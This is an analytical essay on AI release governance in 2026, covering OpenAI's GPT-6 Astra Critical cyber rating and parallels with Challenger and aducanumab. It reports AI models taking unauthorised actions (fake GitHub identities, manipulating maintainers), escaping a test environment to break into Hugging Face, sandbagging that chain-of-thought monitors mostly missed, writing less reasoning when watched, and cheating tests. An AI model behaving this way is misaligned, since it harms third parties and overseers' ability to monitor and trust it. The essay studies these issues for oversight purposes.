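The UK AI Security Institute is also part of a government department, so it isn't independent of ministers. But it publishes many of the findings from its model tests, and developers don't need its agreement to release a model.

In July 2026 the institute tested the cyber abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5. It then disclosed, as Nolan reported, that the models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to manipulate people who maintain software. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off key safeguards, so the results don't show how often the public versions would do this. It is now building new network controls and real-time monitoring.

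The account is more credible because publishing it embarrassed the institute as well as the developers. It also gave outsiders some evidence about Sol that did not come from OpenAI. It is unclear whether the tests took place before Sol's launch on 9 July, but the institute could not have delayed the launch either way. Its access also depends on the developers' cooperation, and Google let it test Gemini 2.5 Pro only after release.

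### Whether the government should have a say

Officials do not lose revenue when a launch slips, so they can ask for another week of tests more easily than a product team can. They may also know which hospitals or power companies are vulnerable and what foreign hackers are planning. A developer can measure whether its model finds software flaws but may have no way to learn these things. There is a good case for letting the government at least ask for time when the risk is cyberattacks, where much of the damage would fall on people who never chose to use the model.

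Expertise is a weaker argument for the current arrangement. The NSA has plenty of expertise in cybersecurity, but the centre that tested GPT-5.6 has little money and no permanent director, and it needed OpenAI's staff available to answer questions. The executive order's threshold also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was dangerous mainly in biology would not necessarily reach it.

Companies can still influence a government that is free of commercial pressure. According to BGR, a May draft of the executive order allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14. Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks reportedly lobbied Trump before he dropped that draft, according to Tech Jack Solutions, which notes that the White House has not confirmed this. Musk and Zuckerberg both run companies that build frontier models.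 An administration that can approve one company's customers and cut off another's could also favour its political allies, even if it has not done so.

Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that the government was turning existing powers into "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, complained of an informal system with no consistent rules. Roytburg and Nolan add that a company cannot appeal. A formal licensing law might restrict developers more, but they would at least know what they had to prove, and a court could review a refusal. The present system relies on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces", in the words of a person familiar with the discussions quoted by Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

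Large companies can cope with such a system more easily because they attended the briefing, know roughly what officials want, and can send experts to Washington for two weeks. Smaller developers and those that release open models fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval, Nolan reported. But excluding open models also spares their developers a month of review, which could help them catch up. The exclusion also leaves a security gap, because powerful open models from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba never go through the process.

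## GPT-6 Astra: the first OpenAI model rated Critical

OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol below "Critical", the highest cybersecurity level in its Preparedness Framework. Its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, reached that level, and OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026, two days after announcing the rating. The April 2025 version of the framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified strong enough safeguards. OpenAI had also written that it expected to revise the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Astra is therefore the best test so far of what a company does when the most serious condition in its own rules is met.

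### From the Hugging Face incident to the Critical rating

In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not one of the models that escaped. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from internal tests and experts' assessments that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical.

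OpenAI announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model counts as Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It also promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

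On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run and much of the work on Astra were still on hold. The new precautions included monitoring, which OpenAI estimated took about a fifth as much computing power as running the model being monitored.

The two-week pause seems to have been mainly a response to a security failure, since OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) places it after the Hugging Face incident. It was not the halt that the framework requires. The suspicion about Astra probably did more to prolong the hold on the largest run. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, once its new requirements were in place, and announced four days later that Astra was Critical.

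The evidence for the rating was strong. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test on which Sol had been competitive with Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI suspected that Astra had memorised some of the flaws during training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In tests led by OpenAI's experts, it also broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. An outside company, Irregular, ran further cyber tests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

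The first condition requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI could have argued that a browser and an operating system were too few. Instead, it accepted the higher rating, with the extra cost and delay. It had also told the public about its suspicion almost four weeks before the release.

### The release and its limits

OpenAI offered Astra widely but restricted what most people could do with it, whereas Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview. The standard version refuses more advanced cybersecurity work, such as writing a working demonstration of an attack, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. A small group of testers got access to those abilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems. WBAP's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Is Rolling Out* (2026) reported that the rollout in ChatGPT was under way by 8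 September.

This approach gives many more people the benefits of the model, but its safety depends on the restrictions working. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to defeat refusals, Astra refused to give forbidden cyber help 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for Sol. An attacker who can keep trying would eventually get past a model that fails one time in twelve, but OpenAI also had separate systems to detect and block misuse. It set these systems cautiously, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that they might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

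OpenAI also had to consider what Astra might do without a malicious user. It took the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face incident and added bait: surrounding systems that a model could attack instead of solving its task. Sol went for the bait in 56% of the tests when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the card to explain how this test related to Astra's training. It added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

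The most troubling results concern monitoring. OpenAI relies partly on reading a model's chain of thought to catch harmful plans, and it acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. In one experiment, testers told each model to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate failures but fewer than 11% of Astra's. According to the card, if Astra tried to underperform covertly, OpenAI "would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

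The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar view. It found that Astra could do much harder mathematics than Sol without writing out any reasoning, and had more control over the reasoning it did write. The institute had little time and could not finish its tests of Astra as an agent, which would have shown more directly whether the model could evade monitoring in practice.

Most of this evidence comes from experiments in which testers told Astra to hide something. A monitor that could see both the model's actions and its reasoning caught every successful attack on the bait. But in the same experiment, Astra wrote less reasoning when told that something was reading it, even when nobody had asked it to hide anything.

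In its 2025 framework, OpenAI anticipated that models might underperform on purpose. One of its possible responses was to use a cautious upper estimate of what such a model can do. Astra's cyber rating needs no such correction because it is already the highest. OpenAI also judged Astra to be below Critical in biology and below even the lower "High" threshold in AI self-improvement. Deliberate underperformance could more easily make these judgements wrong, because both depend partly on the model not doing well.

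OpenAI also accounted for ordinary refusals, a simpler cause of low scores. Astra scored 63% on a 60-question test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, well under the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning level. Many of the lost marks came from refusals. OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%, and it treated Astra as High in biology.

### Whether OpenAI followed its Critical rule

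The 2025 framework contains no standard for Critical safeguards. Its appendix gives examples only for High models, and OpenAI left the safeguards for Critical models to be defined later. The rule to halt development was meant to cover that gap by preventing OpenAI from continuing to build a Critical model before deciding how to contain it.

OpenAI specified its new safeguards in stages. On 7 August it outlined them, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. On 18 August it described the isolation and monitoring requirements in more detail, but wrote that it had only "started implementing" some of them. On 1 September it explained that safeguards for a model like Astra had to deal with malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. These posts contain no standard that an outsider could apply to the next Critical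 model, and OpenAI didn't say in them who set the requirements or who judged them sufficient.

It is debatable whether OpenAI halted development as the rule required. It appears never to have stopped all work on Astra. It paused the work that did not meet its new requirements and continued the rest. On a lenient reading, this was enough, because the rule applies to models that have reached the threshold. OpenAI did not conclude that Astra had reached it until about 1 September, when the new requirements were in place.

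On a stricter reading, OpenAI's obligations began on 6 August. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution, and the framework also requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI only forecasts will become Critical. On this reading, all development should have stopped until the new requirements were complete, but some continued while OpenAI was still writing them.

The lenient reading fits the wording better, but the strict one fits the purpose. OpenAI achieved part of that purpose by holding back its largest training run, which was for future versions of Astra and could have produced an even more dangerous model. Smaller runs also let OpenAI check that the safeguards worked.

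There is less doubt that OpenAI was late in revising its framework. It had written that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. Twelve days after it began to suspect that Astra had reached that level, it announced that it would "evolve" the framework, and it released Astra under the old one. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) took the August announcement as an admission that the rules were out of date. OpenAI did not strictly break its rule, because it had only said that it expected to make the update, not that it would.

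Without the revision, OpenAI had to decide what would count as adequate protection while it was preparing a finished product for release. If it had written the standard a year earlier, executives would have had to show that Astra met it, and an outsider could have compared the two. Waiting did have some advantage, since a standard from 2025 would have missed the lessons of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI could have had both advantages by writing the standard early and then publicly explaining each change it made for Astra.

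### The recommendation and the decision

OpenAI does not appear to have published what the Safety Advisory Group recommended to Sam Altman, the chief executive, about Astra. In its four posts about Astra between 7 August and 3 September, it used "we" throughout and did not mention the group, Altman's part in the decision, or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote that it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". Under the framework, the group is meant to make a finding in almost the same words before it recommends a deployment, so it may have made that finding and recommended Astra's release. But OpenAI could also have written this sentence if a divided group had left the final word to its chair, or if the chief executive had overruled a request for more time.

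OpenAI published most of what it promises the public in such cases, including its test results, its reasons and the weaknesses it knew about. It published them on the day of the release, which it had not done with GPT-4o. OpenAI explained in detail why it thought Astra was safe enough, but said almost nothing about whether anyone inside the company disagreed.

It is also not publicly known whether the board committee reviewed Astra or asked for any of the delays in August. *Path to Astra* attributes those delays to the need to strengthen and test protections.

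On 9 September, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, to the board of its nonprofit. He filled the second seat for a director who does not also sit on the company's board. A campaign website, *OpenAI Report Card*, called the appointment the bare minimum under OpenAI's agreement with California, because the other nine of the 11 directors serve on both boards. Christiano may make later reviews more demanding, but he joined too late to question Astra's release.

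### The Midas Project's allegation

Eleven days after the release, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law, SB 53, at least three times in 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The law requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework.

The complaint rests on OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, not the Preparedness Framework. In the newer document, OpenAI committed to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, OpenAI would place the model in one of three tiers, which would determine the safeguards it had to apply. Forlini found no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, the full release of GPT-5.6 or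 Astra.

The Midas Project emphasized loss of control most, meaning an AI system that escapes human direction. The Preparedness Framework has no such category, so OpenAI's usual assessment cannot replace the missing loss-of-control assessment. The omission is embarrassing in the weeks after OpenAI's own models broke into another company.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied with the law, and described the newer document as explaining how its practices meet particular legal requirements.

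OpenAI has a reasonable defence for Astra on the substance. The card covers cyber and biological risks at length, and its chapters on alignment and monitoring contain more evidence about loss of control than a tier number would. OpenAI may also have assigned the tiers without publishing them, in which case the dispute would be about what it had to disclose. But without published tiers, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which safeguards it had committed to using, or whether it used them.

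The law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for OpenAI. A finding against OpenAI would matter more as a precedent that developers must carry out the assessments in their own published frameworks. California does not appear to have announced a decision on the complaint. Three weeks before the accusation, OpenAI had asked the state to strengthen the same law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

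### The second pause and later releases

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September until 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. This pause was shorter than the one after the Hugging Face incident but seems to have been broader, since the earlier pause covered only some reinforcement learning.

In August, OpenAI had specified safeguards designed so that a single compromised task could not reach the internet by itself. The episode means that either OpenAI had not yet applied them everywhere or they were weaker than it thought. It also casts some doubt on OpenAI's judgement, three weeks earlier, that it was ready to restart its largest run, although OpenAI did notice the problem and stop work that was very valuable to it. The research model's access does not show that the public version of Astra was unsafe, because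 customers use that version under different controls.

By November, OpenAI was running frontier training without a live internet connection and using its strongest models to look for weaknesses in the containment. It had also built a central system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, as it described in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

OpenAI kept releasing products during the September pause. On 22 September it added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the Astra system card. On 29 September it added "dots", agents that run continuously and use Astra to carry out tasks for people. A company can sensibly release finished products while it repairs its training systems, but an agent that is always on gives a Critical model more chances to do something unauthorised than a chatbot that runs only in response to questions.

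Under the 2025 framework, a significant new feature needs a new assessment if the existing reports no longer cover it. OpenAI documented dots in an appendix to the card, but it is not publicly known whether the Safety Advisory Group reviewed them separately. A similar question arose over GPT-4 Turbo in 2023.

On 5 November, *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a specialised OpenAI model for security researchers, with its own system card. OpenAI trained the model to find exploitable flaws and develop fixes while staying within limits the researcher sets, and offered access through the Daybreak programme. Two months after restricting Astra's strongest cyber abilities, OpenAI was offering even stronger ones to people it had approved.

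### Safety cases and reviews at each stage

The summer's incidents involved models that OpenAI had not released, so a review just before launch would have come too late to prevent them. On 28 September, with training still paused, OpenAI published guidelines for an earlier check. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

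The guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff operate a training run, and how they investigate incidents in which a model misbehaves. For a run like the one OpenAI restarted in August, the responsible staff might claim in a safety case that the model cannot reach the internet. They would support this with a description of how the model is isolated, the results of attempts to break that isolation, and a plan in case it fails. Someone else would then look for routes to the internet that they had missed.

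The argument has to be written, challenged and approved. OpenAI had not yet decided who would do each job, but its existing rules suggest how it might divide the work.

The writers would almost certainly be OpenAI's own staff, because only they know the training systems well enough. The people explaining why a run is safe may therefore be the same people who want it to continue. This makes an independent challenge more important here than for an ordinary test report, because a test can produce an unwelcome result whether or not anyone anticipated it, while a written argument contains only the objections that somebody thought to include.

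The Safety Advisory Group is the obvious internal challenger. The four embedded assessors, Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, are possible external challengers, but OpenAI announced that arrangement about ten weeks after releasing Astra.

Staff can apparently stop a training run when they cannot explain an alarm within 30 minutes, but it is unclear whose agreement they need to restart it. The chief executive's final say presumably extends to restarts, though the 2025 framework's procedure for reports and recommendations deals mainly with deployments. OpenAI wrote only that "we restarted" the large run that resumed on 28 August.

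On 18 November OpenAI set out the wider process in *Managing frontier AI risk*. During research, the priority is to contain the model. OpenAI tests the model's alignment before employees can use it, then monitors it closely. Before the public can use it, the company adds protection against misuse and misbehaviour on a much larger scale. A review separates each stage from the next.

Astra had already gone through an early version of this inside OpenAI. The company required it to pass alignment tests before internal use, then gave a limited group access before making it more widely available to staff as a coding agent. That experience shaped the monitoring OpenAI later applied to customers. Releasing a model in stages improves on a single decision at launch because each review can draw on what happened in the previous stage.

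How useful the new stages are will depend on whether the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive treat each review as a separate decision. By the time a model reaches the last review, employees may have relied on it for weeks and the product team may have a launch date, so saying no is probably easiest at the first review.

### Staff who doubt that the strongest models can be released

Six days after OpenAI described its three stages, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported a much deeper disagreement about the last stage. Many employees at the two companies no longer believed that their most powerful internal models could be safely released. Mills drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who described models that were far more capable than anything on sale and difficult or even impossible to contain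 or control in internal tests.

The sources gave two technical reasons. The first was that reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models get better at passing them by cheating, sometimes by bypassing safety measures. The second was that the most advanced models had begun to hide their reasoning or write misleading accounts of it for the monitors. OpenAI's published results for Astra give some support to the second claim, although they concern a weaker model and mostly come from tests in which it was told to hide something.

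Two dozen anonymous sources cannot show how widely employees share these doubts, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. Some sources thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and researchers feared that those executives would put profit before safety.

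These recommendations come from people close to the evidence, but they don't fit OpenAI's channel for raising concerns. Unless the Safety Advisory Group or the board hears these doubts some other way, the public may hear them first, as it did with the well-being council's warning about adult mode.

One proposal under debate is for companies to keep future frontier models internal and sell only products built with them. This would deny criminals direct access to the models, but it would also replace the decision to release a model with a less visible decision to deploy it internally. Internal models can also cause harm, since the models that broke into Hugging Face were internal.

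An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said of the proposal, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic said that its responsibility began in training and included its own use of its models, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. For example, it said it had delayed the first phase of a recent model's training to allow more time for security.

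## Challenger and aducanumab: two documented cases of overruled advice

No AI release has had a public inquiry with full access to the records, and outsiders still don't know what OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended about GPT-6 Astra. Two decisions from other fields are much better documented. In January 1986, NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger after engineers had advised against it, and all seven crew members died. In June 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, although none of its outside advisers had recommended approval. Investigators later questioned many of the people involved and read their documents, so readers can see where the advice went and who never received it.

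### The evening before the Challenger launch

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle. The contractor Morton Thiokol built them in segments, and at each joint two rubber O-rings kept hot gas from escaping. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the boosters. Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight, were above Marshall's managers in the launch chain. The fullest account of what they knew comes from the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman.

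On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature in Florida would be about 26°F (−3°C) at the next morning's planned launch. No shuttle had flown with O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C). Rubber stiffens in the cold, and one engineer, Roger Boisjoly, compared the effect to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. A stiff ring might seal the joint too slowly after ignition, and by then the second ring might not seal either.

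In the first call with Marshall, at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol suggested waiting until at least noon to launch. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, understood this as a recommendation to delay and proposed warning Aldrich. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions and did not warn Aldrich.

The main teleconference began three hours later. Thiokol's engineers explained that the most soot had got past a primary ring on the coldest launch so far, in January 1985. Someone pointed out that soot had also got through on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had leaked far more, but he could not quantify his concern when asked. He had been trying since October to get more data on how O-rings behave in the cold. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then recommended not launching below 53°F.

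The engineers had stronger evidence than they presented. That night the managers compared only the flights with O-ring damage, and the damage showed no obvious pattern between 53°F and 75°F. The Rogers Commission included the undamaged flights and found O-ring damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all 4 flights at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is C(7,4)/C(24,4), or 35/10,626, about 1 in 300. This slightly overstates the case, because the calculation uses a dividing line chosen after the fact. The calculation also cannot predict what would happen at 26°F, far below the temperature of any earlier flight. But Lund's recommendation did not depend on such a prediction, since he was only advising NASA to stay within the temperatures at which it had already flown.

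### The reversal

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, challenged the recommendation. He argued that NASA had no launch rule about joint temperature and that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. He also had some evidence, since an O-ring had sealed in two tests at 30°F, although not in a real joint. Witnesses remembered him asking whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April, but he said the quotation was taken out of context. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

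Thiokol therefore had a veto in practice. Joseph Kilminster, its booster manager, asked for five minutes off the line, and the break lasted about thirty. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol executive in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through their photographs and sketches again, and stopped when they saw they were not persuading the managers. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, agreed to recommend the launch. They reasoned that the first ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen, and that the second would seal if the first did not. According to Boisjoly, no engineer spoke in favour of launching, and nobody polled the engineers.

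Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that a booster was ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and nobody could prove that the joint would fail. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at Marshall's urging, "to accommodate a major customer". Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason said that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him.

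Thiokol had something close to the "no-go" power that Rosenbacke and colleagues want outside supervisors of AI to have, but it withdrew its objection within an hour or so of raising it. A veto is much weaker when its holder depends commercially on the organisation that wants to launch.

### What the launch officials did not know

When the call resumed at about 11 p.m., Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, kept arguing for a delay after the call ended. NASA's managers told him that the decision was not his concern and that they would pass on his views in an advisory capacity.

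Shortly afterwards Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich. They discussed the ships that would recover the boosters from the sea, but not the O-rings. Mulloy thought the O-ring question was settled and was a matter for his own level of management. At 5 a.m. the two men told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern and resolved it, and showed him the signed recommendation to launch. Lucas was outside the launch chain and did not tell Aldrich or Moore.

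Aldrich, Moore and the launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that they had not known about Thiokol's objections. They also had not known that O-ring damage in 1985 had led Marshall to impose a formal constraint on launches, which Mulloy had waived for six flights in a row. Thomas said he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F limit. His statement may reflect hindsight, but the commission also thought a launch would have been highly unlikely if the decision-makers had known all the facts.

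Nobody had invited a safety engineer to the teleconference. The Rogers Commission found that Marshall's head of reliability and quality assurance was responsible for checking the shuttle hardware but reported to the director who oversaw its development.

Another warning did reach Aldrich, but in a weaker form than its author intended. Rockwell had built the orbiter, the part of the shuttle that carried the crew, and worried that ice on the launch pad might damage it. The head of Rockwell's shuttle division told his staff in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell considered a launch unsafe. One of them recalled telling the launch meeting that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich remembered him declining to give an unqualified go-ahead but not asking for a delay. The commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous. It also criticised NASA for not taking the ice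 more seriously, although the ice did not cause the accident.

### Vaughan's explanation

The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the Challenger accident "resulted from mistake, not misconduct", and published her explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* in 1996. She had at first suspected "amoral, calculating managers", as she recalled in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. She told Times Higher Education that the apparent violations she had found were consistent with NASA's own rules. In her account, engineers and managers had together come to accept more and more O-ring damage over several years, a process she called the normalisation of deviance.

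Much of the commission's evidence supports her. The designers had not expected any erosion of the O-rings. When it appeared, engineers worked out how much material a ring could lose and still seal, and Mulloy agreed under questioning that the limits for flight had risen with experience. From the tenth mission onwards, more than half the flights had damage at the main booster joints. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall told NASA headquarters that it was safe to continue flying. In December Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who first put the request in writing, said he did so because he was asked to.

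The philosopher Robert Allinson, in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, objected that Vaughan makes the disaster look inevitable and the administrators look like cogs. His objection is strong for the evening before the launch, because Boisjoly, Thompson and McDonald warned of the danger and waiting for warmer weather was a real option.

Vaughan better explains why Marshall's managers found the 53°F limit hard to accept. Thiokol had repeatedly certified the boosters for flight despite the damage, so the sudden limit seemed inconsistent with its earlier advice. A rule against overruling engineers might have saved Challenger that night, but it would have done much less in the preceding years, when many of the engineers were helping to justify the next flight.

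### NASA's technical authority

In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. Insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles many times before, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had tolerated this without enough engineering justification, while safety staff stayed silent.

The board recommended an independent engineering authority responsible for all technical requirements and any waivers of them. Board member Stephen Turcotte said "the programme should not be deciding its own margins", Warwick reported. Under such an arrangement, Mulloy could not have waived the O-ring constraint himself. The board's chairman, Harold Gehman, told Congress that NASA should not depend on managers to step in at the last moment once pressure over cost and schedule returned, according to SpaceRef's *Space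 Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*.

NASA set up an Engineering and Safety Center, which it described in 2004 as providing independent testing, analysis and review. It also created a technical authority, which it later reorganised. The authority's engineering, safety and medical officials are funded separately from the programmes they check. A programme manager needs their agreement to depart from a technical requirement the officials are responsible for, or to accept a residual risk to people's safety. The manager still formally accepts the risk, and the people exposed to it, such as the crew, must consent. Anyone who disagrees can file a formal dissent and appeal as far as NASA's administrator.

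In 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still break off its tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them and defended his decision publicly, arguing that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely, although one safe flight doesn't prove that Griffin was right. Unlike Aldrich and Moore in 1986, he knew about the objections when he accepted the risk, and the objectors knew why he had rejected their advice.

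### The committee's votes on aducanumab

The FDA often consults a committee of outside experts about a difficult drug. Members receive briefing papers from the agency and the manufacturer, discuss the evidence and usually vote. The meeting is public, and anyone can submit comments beforehand, as the FDA (2020) explained when announcing the aducanumab meeting. The FDA usually follows the committee's recommendation but does not have to.

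Aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm, removes amyloid plaque, a protein build-up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its manufacturer, Biogen, stopped two large trials in March 2019 after an interim analysis suggested that they would fail. Biogen later argued from fuller data that one trial, Study 302, had succeeded, although the other, Study 301, had not. The FDA's advisory committee met on 6 November 2020 and voted on four questions. BioSpace (2020) reported the results of the first two votes, and Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab* reported the other two.

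| Question, in simplified form | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Study 302, viewed without regard to Study 301, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does Study 103, a smaller and earlier trial, provide supporting evidence? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the underlying biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Considering all of this, is it reasonable to treat Study 302 as the main evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

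The wording of the first question favoured Biogen, because members had to disregard the trial that had failed, but only one of the 11 voted yes. The FDA also scheduled discussion before the votes (*Draft Questions*, 2020), so members could give their reasons as well as vote.

### Disagreement inside the FDA

The FDA's neuroscience office, led by Billy Dunn, thought the evidence was good enough to approve aducanumab, but the agency's statisticians did not. Staff of the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce investigated for 18 months and reviewed more than 500,000 pages. Their report, *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), describes how the statisticians gradually lost influence over the review.

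In the year from July 2019, FDA staff and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges, many of them to analyse the data together. The FDA's statisticians took part at first, but received no more invitations to the working group after raising concerns that autumn. The neuroscience office and Biogen then wrote a joint briefing document for the advisory committee, and the statisticians had two or three days to comment on a draft. At one point the FDA wrote a paragraph and asked Biogen to move it into the company's section. An internal FDA review later concluded that a joint document was inappropriate when the agency's offices disagreed so much.

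The statisticians' view still reached the committee. One of them, Tristan Massie, told members that there was "no compelling, substantial evidence" that the drug slowed the disease, and called for another study, according to RAPS's *adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*. Members also complained that the briefing document favoured Biogen, as Citeline's *What Did US FDA Do Wrong In Its Review Of Aducanumab?* reported. Massie could address members directly at a public meeting, without going through the colleagues who had written the summary, but Boisjoly had no such route to Aldrich.

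### Approval on a different basis

In April 2021 an internal FDA council also responded unfavourably to the application. The agency then switched to accelerated approval, which lets it approve a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a surrogate measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The surrogate was the reduction in plaque. At a meeting on 26 April, Patrizia Cavazzoni, the head of the FDA's drug centre, and most of the other senior officials present supported accelerated approval. The head of biostatistics dissented, arguing that the evidence did not justify any kind of approval. The FDA approved the drug on 7 June.

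The new basis for approval was close to the committee's third question, the only one on which the drug had received more yes votes than no votes. But that question was whether the drug affected the biology of the disease, not whether removing plaque would help patients. Dunn had told the committee in November that the FDA was not using amyloid as a surrogate for effectiveness, and in its 2018 guidance the agency had judged the evidence for such surrogates too unreliable. The FDA later explained that it had also relied on data from two similar drugs, some of which had arrived after the meeting. Those data could justify a new question, but they also gave the FDA a good reason to put that question to the committee, although it had no legal duty to do so. On the day of the approval, Dunn (2021), in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease*, thanked the committee for its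 "invaluable" input.

Three members resigned within days. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, called it "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history".

The congressional staff found the approval process "rife with irregularities". They also criticised the original label, which covered everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although the trials had included only people at an early stage. Some of Biogen's managers had doubts about such a broad label, but the company did not object. The staff recommended that the FDA keep proper records of its dealings with companies, set rules for joint briefing documents and update its guidance on Alzheimer's drugs.

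Biogen priced the drug at $56,000 a year but earned only $3 million from it in 2021. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in approved studies. In January 2024 Biogen said it would stop selling the drug and end the trial meant to confirm its benefit. It had until 2029 to complete that trial. Biogen attributed the decision to a change of priorities, not to concerns about safety or effectiveness.

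The withdrawal therefore doesn't settle who was right about the drug. Lecanemab, a related drug, slowed patients' decline in a large trial reported in 2022, so the FDA's theory about plaque may have been at least partly correct, although another related drug, gantenerumab, failed in two large trials. But the committee had judged the evidence for aducanumab itself, and the results of Biogen's trials were inconsistent.

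### What outsiders could check

Critics of the aducanumab decision could object at once, without waiting for a leak or for Congress, because the votes and briefing papers were public and the FDA explained its decision in writing. Anyone could see that the agency had approved the drug on a basis the committee had not considered. By contrast, the public learned from a newspaper that OpenAI's well-being council had opposed adult mode.

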